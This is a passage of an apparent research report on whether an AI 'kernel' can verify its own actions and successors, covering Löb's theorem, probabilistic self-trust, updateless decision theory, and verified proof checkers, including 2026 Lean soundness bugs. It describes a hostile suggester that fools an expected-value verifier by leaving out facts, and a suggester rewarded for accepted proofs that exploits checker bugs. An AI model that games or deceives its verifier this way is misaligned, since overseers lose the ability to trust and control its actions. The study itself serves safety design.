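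The main objection is that a selector proof of consistency is too easy to get. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) describes a much simpler procedure that uses the same two cases as Weaver's argument against reflective coherence. For a number that doesn't encode a proof of 0 = 1, it writes out the mechanical check, and for a number that does, it uses the contradiction. The procedure works even for an inconsistent system.

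Artemov rejects such procedures because they don't correspond to a genuine mathematical argument for consistency. He adds that Gödel's defenders must make similar judgements, since PA can prove some contrived formulas that resemble a statement of its consistency. Grobner agrees that checking the axioms a proof uses adds something, but considers the result weaker than the general statement that Gödel's theorem concerns.

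*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) makes the objection precise. If a program can check each case of a property, T has a selector proof of it exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, the property holds for every number". For T's own consistency, this condition becomes "if T is consistent, T is consistent", which T proves trivially. A selector proof of T's consistency therefore can't reassure anyone who doubts T, although Artemov's underlying argument may still be informative.

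For the register kernel, the engineers have to prove a separate statement for each p and a, of the form "if p is a proof of Safe(a), then a is safe". PA proves each statement, and by Gadsby's result PA also has a selector proof of the whole series. On Artemov's reading, the engineers can then show within PA that whatever the kernel approves is safe, whereas the usual reading is that they have shown only that this follows if PA is consistent.

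Neither reading lets the kernel trust a line of successors. If the kernel has to apply the procedure to each proof as B produces it, B can only suggest actions. Designers could instead let the kernel start B once it has a selector proof covering all of B's possible actions. The kernel could then approve one generation of successors, which act on ordinary proofs in T. But it couldn't approve a B that also accepts selector proofs, because, as Gadsby notes, T can't give a selector proof of the consistency of any system that includes T and the statement that T is consistent.

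### What each logic would support

Engineers can already establish claim (b), that whatever the kernel approves is safe, by reasoning in PA+1. A logic that vouched for itself would at most spare them from using that stronger system. They would need such a logic more for claim (c), that whatever the kernel's successors approve is safe, because the AI has to do the reasoning for that claim.

| Approach | Claim (b) | Claim (c) |
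|---|---|---|
| Willard's arithmetics | Not in general; the kernel can prove its logic consistent, but not that its conclusions are true | No |
| Weaver's assertibility | Only in the weaker sense that approved actions are assertibly safe | No, unless successors only think and the first agent does all the acting |
| Ahrenbach's logics | No, because their account of knowledge is inconsistent for agents that can form N | No |
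| Artemov's scheme | Yes for the registers, if a selector proof counts as proof of the general claim | No; at most one generation, if the kernel may act on selector proofs |

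## Does reasoning with probabilities remove the obstacle?

Löb's theorem doesn't limit an agent that assigns probabilities to statements rather than only proving them. Such an agent can consistently trust its own later judgements, and under strong assumptions it gains nothing by rewriting itself. But a kernel that accepts probable safety instead of proof loses much of its protection against a hostile suggester.

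### How well a system can know its own probabilities

Probabilities usually describe uncertainty about the world, but they can also describe uncertainty about mathematical questions that nobody has time to settle. Nobody knows the digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰, so a sensible person would give a 10% probability that it is a 7. P(φ) is the probability that a system gives to a statement φ. The system gives probability 1 to everything it can prove, and P(φ) and P(not φ) add up to 1.

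Trouble starts when the system reasons about P itself. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S that is equivalent to "P(S) is less than 30%". Suppose the system always knows exactly what its probabilities are:

- If P(S) is less than 30%, the system is certain of this. It is therefore certain that S is true, so P(S) is 100%.
- If P(S) is 30% or more, the system is certain of this too. It is therefore certain that S is false, so P(S) is 0.

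Both cases contradict themselves, so no system can have exact knowledge of its own probabilities. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that a system can still know them to within any margin, however small. Their principle is:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

P(S) still can't be below 30%, and by the same reasoning it can't be above 30%, but it can be exactly 30%. The principle then makes the system certain only that P(S) lies between, say, 29.99% and 30.01%. It can consistently give a 30% probability to P(S) being slightly below 30%, as S states, and a 70% probability to P(S) being 30% or slightly above. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that a single P can satisfy the principle for every sentence at once.

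The theorem gives no method for calculating P, and no program can calculate it. The system is also certain of some false statements. Let G be a statement equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the system would be certain of this and so certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. So P(G) is 1, which means the system is certain of G even though G is false. The system is also certain that P(G) exceeds 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. Like Herreshoff's agents, which find every number clean but believe that some number isn't, it is right about each of these bounds but wrongly certain that P(G) is less than 1.

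The button that nobody presses causes trouble here as well. Suppose that a line of agents share one P, and each presses the button unless P gives at least a 99% probability to some later agent pressing it. Agent 7 can expect one of two things:

1. The probability that somebody after agent 8 presses the button is below 99%. Agent 8 will then press it. By the principle, the system is certain that this probability is below 99%, so it is certain that agent 8 will press. Agent 7 can wait.
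2. The probability that somebody after agent 8 presses the button is at least 99%. The probability that somebody after agent 7 presses it is at least as high, so agent 7 can wait.

Agent 7 waits in both cases. The same argument applies to every other agent, so no agent ever presses the button, although all of them are at least 99% sure that somebody will.

### Why Löb's theorem fails

Also in 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilities, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, took this as the starting point for a new approach to tiling. A probabilistic version of the theorem would state that if a system proves "if P(φ) is at least 90%, then φ", it also proves φ. To see that this is false, let φ be the contradiction 0 = 1:

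1. The system proves that 0 and 1 differ, so it knows that it gives this a probability above 99%.
2. It knows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, so it proves that P(0 = 1) is below 1%.
3. It therefore proves "if P(0 = 1) is at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because a conditional holds whenever its "if" part is false.

The system has proved the conditional without proving that 0 = 1. T can't do the same for the corresponding conditional about provability. T proves that 0 and 1 differ, but by Gödel's second theorem it can't prove that it doesn't also prove 0 = 1. A high probability for one statement forces a low probability for its negation, but T can't prove that a proof of one statement rules out a proof of its negation.

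In the probabilistic version, Löb's argument fails at P3, the step from □L to □□L. Here L is equivalent to "if P(L) is at least 90%, then φ". The argument requires that whenever P(L) is at least 90%, the system is certain of that fact. But if P(L) is exactly 90%, the system may be certain only that P(L) is at least some lower number, such as 89.99%. That number can be as close to 90% as one likes, but the proof still fails because any lower number is not enough to establish the condition in L.

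Armstrong showed that one objection to self-trust doesn't apply to probabilistic agents. As Demski and colleagues note, he didn't show that any such agent would approve its successors. The register kernel would still need a reason to believe that any action that program B rates at least 99.9% likely to be safe really is that likely to be safe, including actions nobody has thought of yet.

MIRI researchers later developed reflective oracles, which let agents hold probabilistic beliefs about other agents of the same kind. Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, points out that these rely on a kind of prophecy, in which a computation can see the output of any computation, including its own, in advance. That makes trust easy, but the Vingean principle rules out relying on it.

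### Trusting one's later beliefs

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A computer can run it, though very slowly. The method treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30%. The traders are programs, and each day the method sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

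Suppose the price of "this digit of π is a 7" stayed at 30 cents for one distant digit after another, but only a tenth of those digits turned out to be 7s. A trader who kept selling these shares would make an average of 20 cents on each, and the total profit would grow without limit. The method rules out unlimited profit of this kind, so its prices must approach 10 cents.

Similar reasoning lets Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the system comes to trust its later beliefs. Suppose that today it assigns a 60% chance to the possibility that in a year it will give φ a probability above 90%. It must then give a probability of at least 54% (90% of 60%) to both this happening and φ being true. Otherwise, a trader could exploit the difference between today's prices and next year's. The theorem allows some error, which shrinks towards zero as the system keeps running and considers more statements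 of the same kind. The system doesn't need to know what it will believe next year, so this form of trust satisfies the Vingean principle.

However, the theorem is about beliefs, and several gaps remain when an agent has to act on them:

- **Early mistakes.** The guarantee concerns the long run. Demski and colleagues write that the early beliefs "can be almost anything", and the system may make any finite number of mistakes. For a kernel, one mistake may be enough to cause a catastrophe.
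- **Actions never taken.** If the system wrongly believes that writing 2 and 6 will lose 1,000 points, it won't write them, so it may never find out that it was wrong. Designers could make it try every action occasionally, but some actions are too dangerous to try.
- **Other reasoners.** The theorem covers a system's trust in its own later beliefs, not in those of a successor with a different design.

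Demski has since taken up the last gap. *Abram Demski*, MATS's 2026 description of the research he offered to supervise in its fellowship programme, proposes a model with two logical inductors. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents progress in AI. The aim is to find out when one should trust the other.

Since leaving this early research on reflection, Christiano and colleagues have worked on heuristic estimators, which offer another kind of self-trust. A heuristic estimator makes its best guess from the arguments it has been given, and revises the guess when given a new one. For example, it might assume that two digits in a table are unrelated and estimate that both are 7 in 1% of cases. If it is then given an argument showing that the second digit always copies the first, it raises the estimate to 10%.

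An estimator could treat its own reliability in the same defeasible way, presuming that its estimates are not too high or too low on average until it is given an argument that they are. This presumption doesn't commit it to the truth of everything it concludes, so the premise of Löb's theorem isn't met. But the estimates depend on which arguments the estimator is given, so someone who selects the arguments can push the estimates up or down.

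### Agents that gain nothing by changing

Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent responds to each observation in the way it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything, given the probabilities it held then.

To see why this helps with tiling, imagine a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10, and on tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An agent that updates on what it sees will refuse to pay after seeing heads, because it would then lose $10 and gain nothing. So before the toss, it would rather turn itself into an agent that pays. An agent that follows UDT already pays, so it has no such reason to change.

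A policy lists one action for each observation the agent might make. In the version called UDT 1.1, the agent chooses the whole policy with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they overwrite other entries in the list.

Every self-modifying policy has an effective policy, which produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification. Suppose an agent's policy is to rewrite its evening entry each morning, from "do nothing" to "write 2 and 6". Under the effective policy, the evening entry is "write 2 and 6" from the start, and the agent goes through the same motions in the morning without changing anything. Demski and colleagues give the example of a robot that could alter its circuits with a soldering iron but, under the effective policy, only pretends to.

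They then assume that the world is fair, meaning that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. A fair world may punish an agent for walking east, since it could have walked elsewhere, but not for running code written in C++ instead of Python. Under this assumption, an agent that follows UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy:

1. Take any self-modifying policy, and let E be its effective policy.
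2. E contains no self-modification, so E is its own effective policy.
3. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy, and by fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. So whatever the agent could achieve by modifying itself, it could achieve equally well without doing so.

The theorem removes one motive for self-modification, but an agent that is indifferent to a change may still make it. The theorem also holds for any utility function, including a harmful one. The fairness assumption leaves out the usual reason for rewriting a program, which is to get the same answers faster.

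Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because one huge calculation settles every action in advance, so the agent never has to trust a later decision. They turn to UDT 1.0, which chooses the response to each observation separately. This makes the Vingean principle relevant again, but it also creates a coordination problem.

Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, then pressing red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, and pressing green is worth only 0.2 × $10 = $2. So it may press red both times, even though green would earn twice as much. Such an agent would gain by modifying itself to follow UDT 1.1.

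A theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore has to exclude problems of this kind. In their first attempt, Demski and colleagues assume that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions looks at least as good too. The theorem follows easily, but they call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts to having the agent believe that its decisions are good. Their second attempt gives the agent reasons for that belief. It considers an action M, which the agent could take now to force itself to do x later, and shows that M is no better than an ordinary action:

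| Step | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| M changes only the later entry, and x is not itself a self-modification | Limited self-modification |
| M is worth the same as its harmless look-alike would be if the agent were going to do x later anyway | Fine-grained fairness |
| That is worth no more than the best pair of actions, one for now and one for later | None; this is what "best" means |
| The best pair is worth no more than the best action now, combined with "later, I do my part of the best pair, whatever it is" | Faith in joint argmax |
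| The agent's later part of the best pair is also the best later action considered alone | Action coordination |
| The agent already expects to take the best later action, so forcing itself to do x gains nothing | Knowledge of its decision procedure |

The agent knows how it will decide but not what, as the Vingean principle requires. It can follow this argument for trusting itself, which never needs the step from □φ ("φ is provable") to φ.

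Demski and colleagues consider some of these assumptions too strong. Faith in joint argmax (the option with the highest value) requires the agent to know, or overestimate, how good its best option will be before it knows which option that is. They compare this to knowing how good a chess move will be before choosing it. If careful analysis would reveal a move with a 60% chance of winning, the agent must already expect at least a 60% chance from "whatever move I choose". They admit that this almost violates the Vingean principle.

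They also call the limits on self-modification severe. An agent that rewrites its whole program changes far more than one entry. They expect that future theorems can allow larger changes, but not every permanent change, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of something that lasts forever. The argument also requires P to describe itself, including expectations within expectations. The 2013 system could handle this consistently, but no computer can run it.

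Logical induction can run on a computer, but it doesn't combine well with UDT. An updateless agent relies on the probabilities it held at the start, and a logical inductor's initial probabilities are practically arbitrary. To choose a policy, the agent would also have to consider everything it might come to believe after thinking longer. A complete description of its future beliefs is far longer than any statement the inductor currently assigns a probability to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for these long statements, but Demski and colleagues regard the rules as incomplete.

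### Allowing for error and ignorance

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a 2018 forum post, tried to prove tiling for agents that maximise expected utility and look only one step ahead. It assumes that the agent can work out what any rival program would do next. Suppose a reward depends on a dance that the agent only half remembers but another program knows. The agent might have reason to turn itself into that program. But if it can calculate the program's next step, it can copy that step without changing itself.

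This is a good answer for rivals that are easy to run. But an agent usually wants a smarter successor because it can't work out what the successor would do, so it can't copy the successor's choices. The proof also relies on exact equalities that logical inductors reach only in the limit. The proof fails if the agent ever explores, because an exploratory action isn't the one that looks best, but without exploration the agent's beliefs about untried actions may be nonsense.

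Two later papers relax different parts of the 2025 theorems. Demski (2026) reports in *Understanding Trust Project Update* that his next paper, *Communication & Trust*, no longer treats self-modification as a separate class of actions whose effects are certain. Instead, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is more realistic, since a robot can damage its own circuits by walking into a wall, but Demski calls the improvement incremental.

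The other paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, deals with the agent's ignorance of its own future choices. It replaces the assumption of joint argmax with a weaker one, that the agent underestimates its best option by at most ε. The agent then prefers self-modification by at most ε, because the other steps in the argument don't magnify the error. If the agent learns from experience under suitable conditions, the average error falls to zero over time.

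An agent's average error can fall toward zero while it continues to make serious errors. Suppose it makes a large error at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and none in between. After a million steps it has made 1,000 errors, or one per thousand steps. After a billion steps the rate has fallen to about one in 32,000, but the number of errors has risen to more than 31,000. That is acceptable for an agent that loses a little utility with each error, but not for a kernel that must survive a billion self-modifications when each error may be irreversible.

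*Tiling Without Omniscience* needs further assumptions. In one version, learning what the agent does in one situation must not change the probabilities of what it does in another. A second version drops this assumption, but guarantees tiling only among policies that meet a condition the agent can check, and these may not include the best policy. In a third, the agent tries every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. In the register example, it would keep writing 3 and 5 forever, losing 1,000 points each time.

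All three versions also assume that the modified agent keeps the same system of beliefs. If the successor has its own logical inductor, the proof fails, and the paper leaves that case open. So these theorems do not yet cover an AI that builds a new kind of reasoner, the case that made the Löbian obstacle important. In his research description for MATS, Demski refers to "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another.

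### What a kernel would lose

Even if these problems were solved and a kernel could approve actions and successors by their expected value, it would lose monotonicity, the property of logic that adding premises never invalidates a proof. If T proves that writing 2 and 6 is safe, the proof remains valid whatever else anyone learns, but new information can overturn a judgement of expected value.

The registers can't illustrate this, because the kernel can simply check the sum and product. Suppose instead that the suggester proposes opening a water valve in a greenhouse. Watering the plants earns 20 points, a burst pipe loses 1,000, and doing nothing scores 0. The kernel opens the valve if the expected score is above 0:

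| What the verifier knows | Chance of a burst pipe | Expected score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valves of this type burst the pipe once in 200 openings | 0.5% | 0.995 × 20 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 14.9 | Open |
| The pipe is also frozen | 50% | 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −490 | Do nothing |
| The frozen pipe is also a flexible kind that rarely bursts | 0.1% | 0.999 × 20 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 18.98 | Open |

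Each decision is correct given what the verifier knows at the time, and each new fact reverses the previous one. This helps an agent that gathers its own evidence. Suppose that out of 10,000 valve openings, 90 involve frozen pipes and cause 45 bursts, while the other 9,910 cause 5. An agent that always opens the valve averages 14.9 points. One that checks for frost first, and leaves frozen pipes alone, averages about 19.3.

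A hostile suggester can use the same figures against the kernel. It can wait until the pipe is frozen before each proposal to open the valve, and mention only that valves of this type burst the pipe once in 200 openings. That statistic is true, so checking it reveals no error. The kernel approves every proposal and loses an average of 490 points each time.

In the original design, the suggester could leave out any fact, because no omission could make a harmful action provably safe. If the verifier judges actions by expected value instead, the suggester can cause harm by leaving out facts, without making a false statement. The verifier therefore has to account for what the suggester has left out and why it is making this proposal now.

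If the verifier had to look for missing facts itself, it would need knowledge of frost, pipes and whatever else might matter. It would then grow into the kind of large learned system that the kernel was supposed to spare designers from verifying. A second suggester could argue against each proposal, but this would help only if it found the missing fact and wasn't cooperating with the first.

Another option is to require a formal proof that a fixed probability model gives the action a good expected score. That proof is as permanent as any other, but it covers only the model and the evidence supplied. If the evidence leaves out the frost, the pipe may still burst even though the proof is valid.

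The verifier could also require a good expected score in every case on a fixed list, such as frozen and unfrozen pipes. Learning which case holds can't then overturn its approval, because the action has already passed in all of them. In the example, the kernel would leave the valve closed until a trusted thermometer ruled out frost. This restores some of the stability of proof, but the verifier would reject many good actions and still give no protection against a danger that isn't on the list.

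The verifier's errors are more dangerous when it judges successors, because a suggester can search through a huge number of candidate programs and needs only one that the verifier misjudges. If the verifier wrongly approves one harmful program in a million, and the suggester generates ten million harmful programs, about ten will pass on average.

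## What has been learned from verified kernels in real software?

A verifier that only checks proofs gives a hostile suggester much less to exploit, as long as the verifier's own code is correct. Engineers have proved code correct for an operating system and for part of a processor, but those proofs involve no self-reference. Some proof checkers come closer to the kernel proposal, because people have used them to verify those same checkers or their replacements.

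### An operating system and a processor

An operating system's kernel is the part that has full control of the hardware and decides which memory each program may use. The register gate would depend on a kernel, because the gate's proof assumes that the suggester can't write to the registers, and on an ordinary computer the operating system has to enforce that.

seL4 is an operating-system kernel that its designers kept small enough to verify. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that completed the proof in 2009, it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which gives the processor instructions directly. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out the assembly and the code that starts the machine. It took 200,000 lines of proof script, or about 27 for each line of C. People wrote the script by hand and a proof checker called Isabelle checked it. The whole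 project, including the design and a good deal of new research, took about 25 person-years.

The theorem about the seL4 kernel is that its C code does only what the specification allows. The published account, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code were correct. The group has since extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so the proof no longer depends on the compiler being correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, including that about 340 lines of ARM assembly are correct and that the hardware behaves as the model predicts.

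The proof also leaves out the management of a buffer in which the processor stores recent translations of memory addresses. If the kernel takes memory away from a program but an old entry stays in the buffer, the program could keep using that memory even though the verified C code worked correctly.

Intel used formal proof to verify the part of its Core i7 processor that carries out arithmetic and other basic operations. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that the work took about twenty person-years. Intel was confident enough in the results to drop its usual coverage-driven testing for this part.

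The main method was symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit on letters instead of particular numbers. If a small circuit receives a and b and produces "a and not b, or b and not a", a program can confirm that this matches the specification "exactly one of them is 1", which checks all four cases at once. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ cases, too many to test one by one.

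Both projects proved claim (a), that an implementation meets its specification. Neither seL4 nor the processor has to evaluate proofs, so Gödel's second theorem was not an obstacle.

### A proof checker that verifies its neighbours

Many theorem provers already separate a suggester, a large program that searches for a proof, from a verifier, a much smaller program that checks every step. In HOL Light, a prover for higher-order logic (HOL), only a kernel of about 400 lines can create objects of type "theorem", so mistakes in the rest of the program can't produce a false theorem.

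Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, set out to verify this kernel using HOL Light. By Gödel's second theorem, HOL can't prove its own consistency, so Harrison proved two nearby results:

- HOL with an extra axiom, called I, proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

One can prove a logic consistent by describing a collection of sets in which all its axioms are true. HOL's axiom of infinity requires an infinite set of basic objects. HOL also has functions on those objects, functions on those functions, and so on, which need larger and larger sets. A single set large enough to contain all of them would complete the proof. HOL can't prove that such a set exists, so Axiom I asserts that one does. Standard set theory can prove this, so few mathematicians would object to the axiom.

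Without the axiom of infinity, one basic object is enough. Every set in the collection is then finite, and any infinite set is large enough to hold them all. Full HOL has an infinite set, so the second proof needs no new axiom.

The second result is useful even though nobody uses the weaker logic. Harrison points out that almost all the implementation bugs in HOL provers have involved renaming variables, and these lead to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. For example, "there is a y different from x" is true of every number x, but if a careless program replaces x with y, it becomes "there is a y different from y", which is false. A consistency proof for the weaker logic would expose a kernel that made this mistake.

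A bug in HOL Light could in principle have let it accept a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought a bug was unlikely to show up only in that proof, and noted that Isabelle, whose internal design is quite different, can recheck HOL Light's proofs. The model of the kernel left out the rules for introducing definitions and simplified some features of the code that the logic could not represent directly.

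### How Milawa replaces its own checker

HOL Light's kernel stayed the same while Harrison studied it, whereas Jared Davis's prover Milawa replaces its checker ten times. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes a starting kernel of 1,700 lines, about 800 of which form the Level 1 checker. This checker accepts only proofs that spell out every elementary step, so its proofs soon become enormous. Each later checker accepts more kinds of step, which makes its proofs shorter.

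The Level 2 checker adds 26 rules. One of them goes from "A or B" to "B or A" in a single step. At Level 1, the same inference takes three lines:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or B | Given |
| 2 | Not A, or A | An elementary rule allows this for any A |
| 3 | B or A | Another elementary rule combines lines 1 and 2: if A is true, so is "B or A", and if not, line 1 gives B |

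Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 then works as follows:

1. For each new rule, Davis writes a function that expands it into Level 1 steps. For the rule above, the function takes any proof of "A or B" and adds lines 2 and 3.
2. Davis proves that if the Level 1 checker accepts the proof that goes in, it will also accept the longer proof that comes out, and that the longer proof has the right conclusion.
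3. It follows by induction that one could expand every new step in a Level 2 proof. So for every proof that the Level 2 checker accepts, there is a Level 1 proof of the same statement. Davis and Myreen call this the fidelity claim.
4. The Level 1 checker checks a complete proof of the fidelity claim. Only then will the kernel install the Level 2 checker.

This first proof involved 4,188 theorems and took up 1.7 gigabytes. Most of the theorems were general groundwork, not facts about the new rules.

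Milawa doesn't need the soundness schema because its fidelity claim is only about which formulas two programs accept, not whether those formulas are true. If □φ means "φ has a Level 1 proof" and N(φ) means "φ has a Level 2 proof", the claim is that N(φ) → □φ for every φ.

Suppose Milawa instead had to prove N(φ) → φ, meaning that whatever the new checker accepts is true. The new checker still accepts every Level 1 proof, so □φ → N(φ). Together these would give the soundness schema, □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, Milawa could prove □φ → φ only for statements φ that it could already prove.

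After installing the new checker, the kernel records φ as a theorem whenever that checker accepts a proof of φ. As Moore notes in *Milawa*, nobody has to write out the corresponding Level 1 proof, because Davis has proved that it exists. Weaver's machine lacked permission to act on □φ alone. In Milawa, that permission is in the kernel's code, not among the axioms.

As with Weaver's box rule, this permission to install a new checker is safe only if the original logic is sound, not just consistent. If the logic were PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, it would prove □φ for every φ. Milawa could then install a checker that accepted anything, including 0 = 1.

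Davis and Myreen worked outside Milawa, in HOL4, whose logic is much stronger. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, and that the software running the kernel executes it correctly down to the machine code. The proof still assumes that their model of the processor is accurate and that a small amount of unverified input and output code works.

The later replacements follow the same pattern. The fidelity claim always refers to the Level 1 checker, so the standard stays fixed while the program changes, and no level proves less than the one before. The Level 1 checker ran out of memory on one test proof after using more than 25 gigabytes. Checking the same proof took almost nine hours at Level 2 and less than three minutes at Level 11.

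### The assumption Gödel's theorem requires

Milawa's soundness could be proved in a stronger system, but anyone who verifies a checker in a logic about as strong as the one it checks has to add an assumption.

Candle is a version of HOL Light in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. Its developers proved in HOL4 that every theorem it produces is true, and their proof covers the rules for definitions that Harrison left out. Because HOL4 and Candle use essentially the same logic, the soundness theorem assumes that a suitable universe of sets exists, which HOL4 can't prove without further axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar made a similar assumption for the reflection principle behind model polymorphism.

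MetaRocq applies the same idea to Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. It includes a checker for the core of Rocq's language, proved correct in Rocq. In this language a proof is a kind of program, and MetaRocq assumes that simplifying any such program step by step eventually finishes. That assumption implies consistency, because a proof of a contradiction would have to simplify to a finished form, and no finished form proves a contradiction. Rocq can't prove the assumption about its own full logic, so MetaRocq takes it as an axiom.

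*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a proof checker for Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians. The checker can check the whole of Lean's main mathematical library and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official one. It is written in Lean, so Lean can be used to prove theorems about it, but the paper reports only the first steps towards a proof that the checker is correct.

A complete proof would need an assumption here too. Lean can prove, for each number n separately, that set theory with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent. Proving Lean's consistency requires all these cases at once. The single statement "for every n, there are n inaccessible cardinals" would be enough, but Lean can't derive it from the separate cases. The same limitation applies to PA with Goodstein sequences.

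Many mathematicians accept the extra assumption made in each case. Programming mistakes are more likely to cause trouble than a false axiom about infinite sets, and these projects can catch such mistakes.

### Bugs in kernels that people trusted

Milawa's 1,700-line kernel was designed to be simple and obviously correct, and many careful people had read the code. The proof in HOL4 still turned up two bugs they had missed. One was a harmless omission from a table, and the other allowed the kernel to accept certain badly formed definitions. Davis and Myreen saw no way to derive a false statement from either.

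Lean's kernel had much more serious problems in the summer of 2026. Its developers had added features for speed and convenience over the years, and nobody had completed a proof that the code was correct. The most striking case concerned the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. In July, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof, which both Lean and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted (Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?*).

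The "disproof" exploited a gap in Lean's treatment of nested data types, where the kernel failed to check some of the information it received. Nanoda did not have this gap, but it had an unrelated bug, and *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a release note from Lean's developer, Lean FRO, explains that one proof could exploit both at the same time. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying that they published a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

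Four other flaws came to light within weeks of this one, and each allowed someone to prove a contradiction. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, for the first of those below. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes the other three, and its *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) credits them to Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models.

| Flaw | Would another check have caught it? |
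|---|---|
| A hostile program running alongside the kernel could get a false proof accepted | Yes, if the check ran in a separate process |
| The kernel's answer to whether two expressions were equal depended on which comparisons it had made earlier | Yes; nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| A test for whether an expression was a proposition answered "no" to some badly formed expressions that it should have rejected | Not by nanoda, which accepted the same false proof; Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean would have rejected it |
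| A counter of references to an object in memory could overflow and return to zero, which corrupted the memory | Yes, by checkers that don't use Lean's own runtime software |

The second flaw came from an attempt to save time. Lean's equality test is conservative and sometimes fails to detect that two expressions are equal. It might confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, but not that a equals c. The kernel stored the first two results and combined them, so it now accepted a and c as equal when it previously would not have. A carefully designed input exploited this change to make the kernel construct two mismatched parts of one definition.

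The fourth flaw was an overflowing counter, not an error in logic. The 32-bit counter can record about 4.3 billion references before it starts again from zero, and the attack required a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Mistakes in the software around the kernel can do similar damage. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof of a few lines that Lean accepted because of a fault in a text-handling function.

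The flaws Selsam reported all required a deliberately constructed input, which mathematicians proving ordinary theorems don't usually produce, so they have little reason to worry about these flaws. But an AI's kernel receives its proofs from an unverified suggester. If training rewards the suggester whenever the kernel accepts a proof, the suggester may find a bug in the checker more easily than a real proof. The reliability of proof checkers in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform as the kernel of an AI.

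Several independent checkers help because disagreements between them expose bugs, as Lean FRO (2026) argues. The protection against accidental errors is very strong. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in a million. But an attacker searching deliberately needs only one bug in each checker and a proof that triggers both, so a second checker may only double the work. Checkers with a common origin give even less protection. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that Lean4Lean, which Carneiro derived from the official kernel, probably shares some of that kernel's bugs.

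A proof that the checker is correct gives stronger assurance than a second checker. Davis and Myreen's theorem covers every possible input, including hostile ones, and extends to the machine code. It also covers cases where a number grows too large for Milawa's runtime software and the program stops with an error message. Lean's kernel lacked such a proof, and its developers relied on being able to repair it quickly. A kernel that nobody may change can't be repaired, so its designers would need the proof before switching the AI on.

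### Proofs written by AI

When Yudkowsky described chip verification in 2006, people chose the lemmas and programs filled in the steps. AI systems now do both. *Revisiting Soundness for Occurrence Typing, Semantically* (2026) proves a result about a programming language and includes a Lean version of the proof, about 3,600 lines long. Claude Fable 5 wrote the first version from a draft of the authors' technical report, and the authors and AI tools have since improved it. Trail of Bits contrasts its own few lines on Fermat's Last Theorem with the vast size of Claude's proof.

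A year earlier, tools still depended heavily on outside help. *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reports that a tool called Cobblestone could prove up to 58% of the theorems in its tests when a user or another program supplied a proof outline or useful lemmas.

AI has also made verified programs more practical. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes formal proofs about critical parts of the company's blockchain software. The work exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed when reviewing the code. A proof checker accepts a proof only if it covers every case in the specification, including those a human or AI reviewer might overlook.

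If proofs took less work to write, engineers could verify a larger and more useful kernel. Most of seL4's 25 person-years went into work of a kind that AI can now take on, though 3,600 lines is still far short of 200,000. The suggester could also find more of the proofs the kernel requires, so the kernel would have to block fewer good actions. The same skill makes it easier to search for bugs, as Lean's developers discovered.

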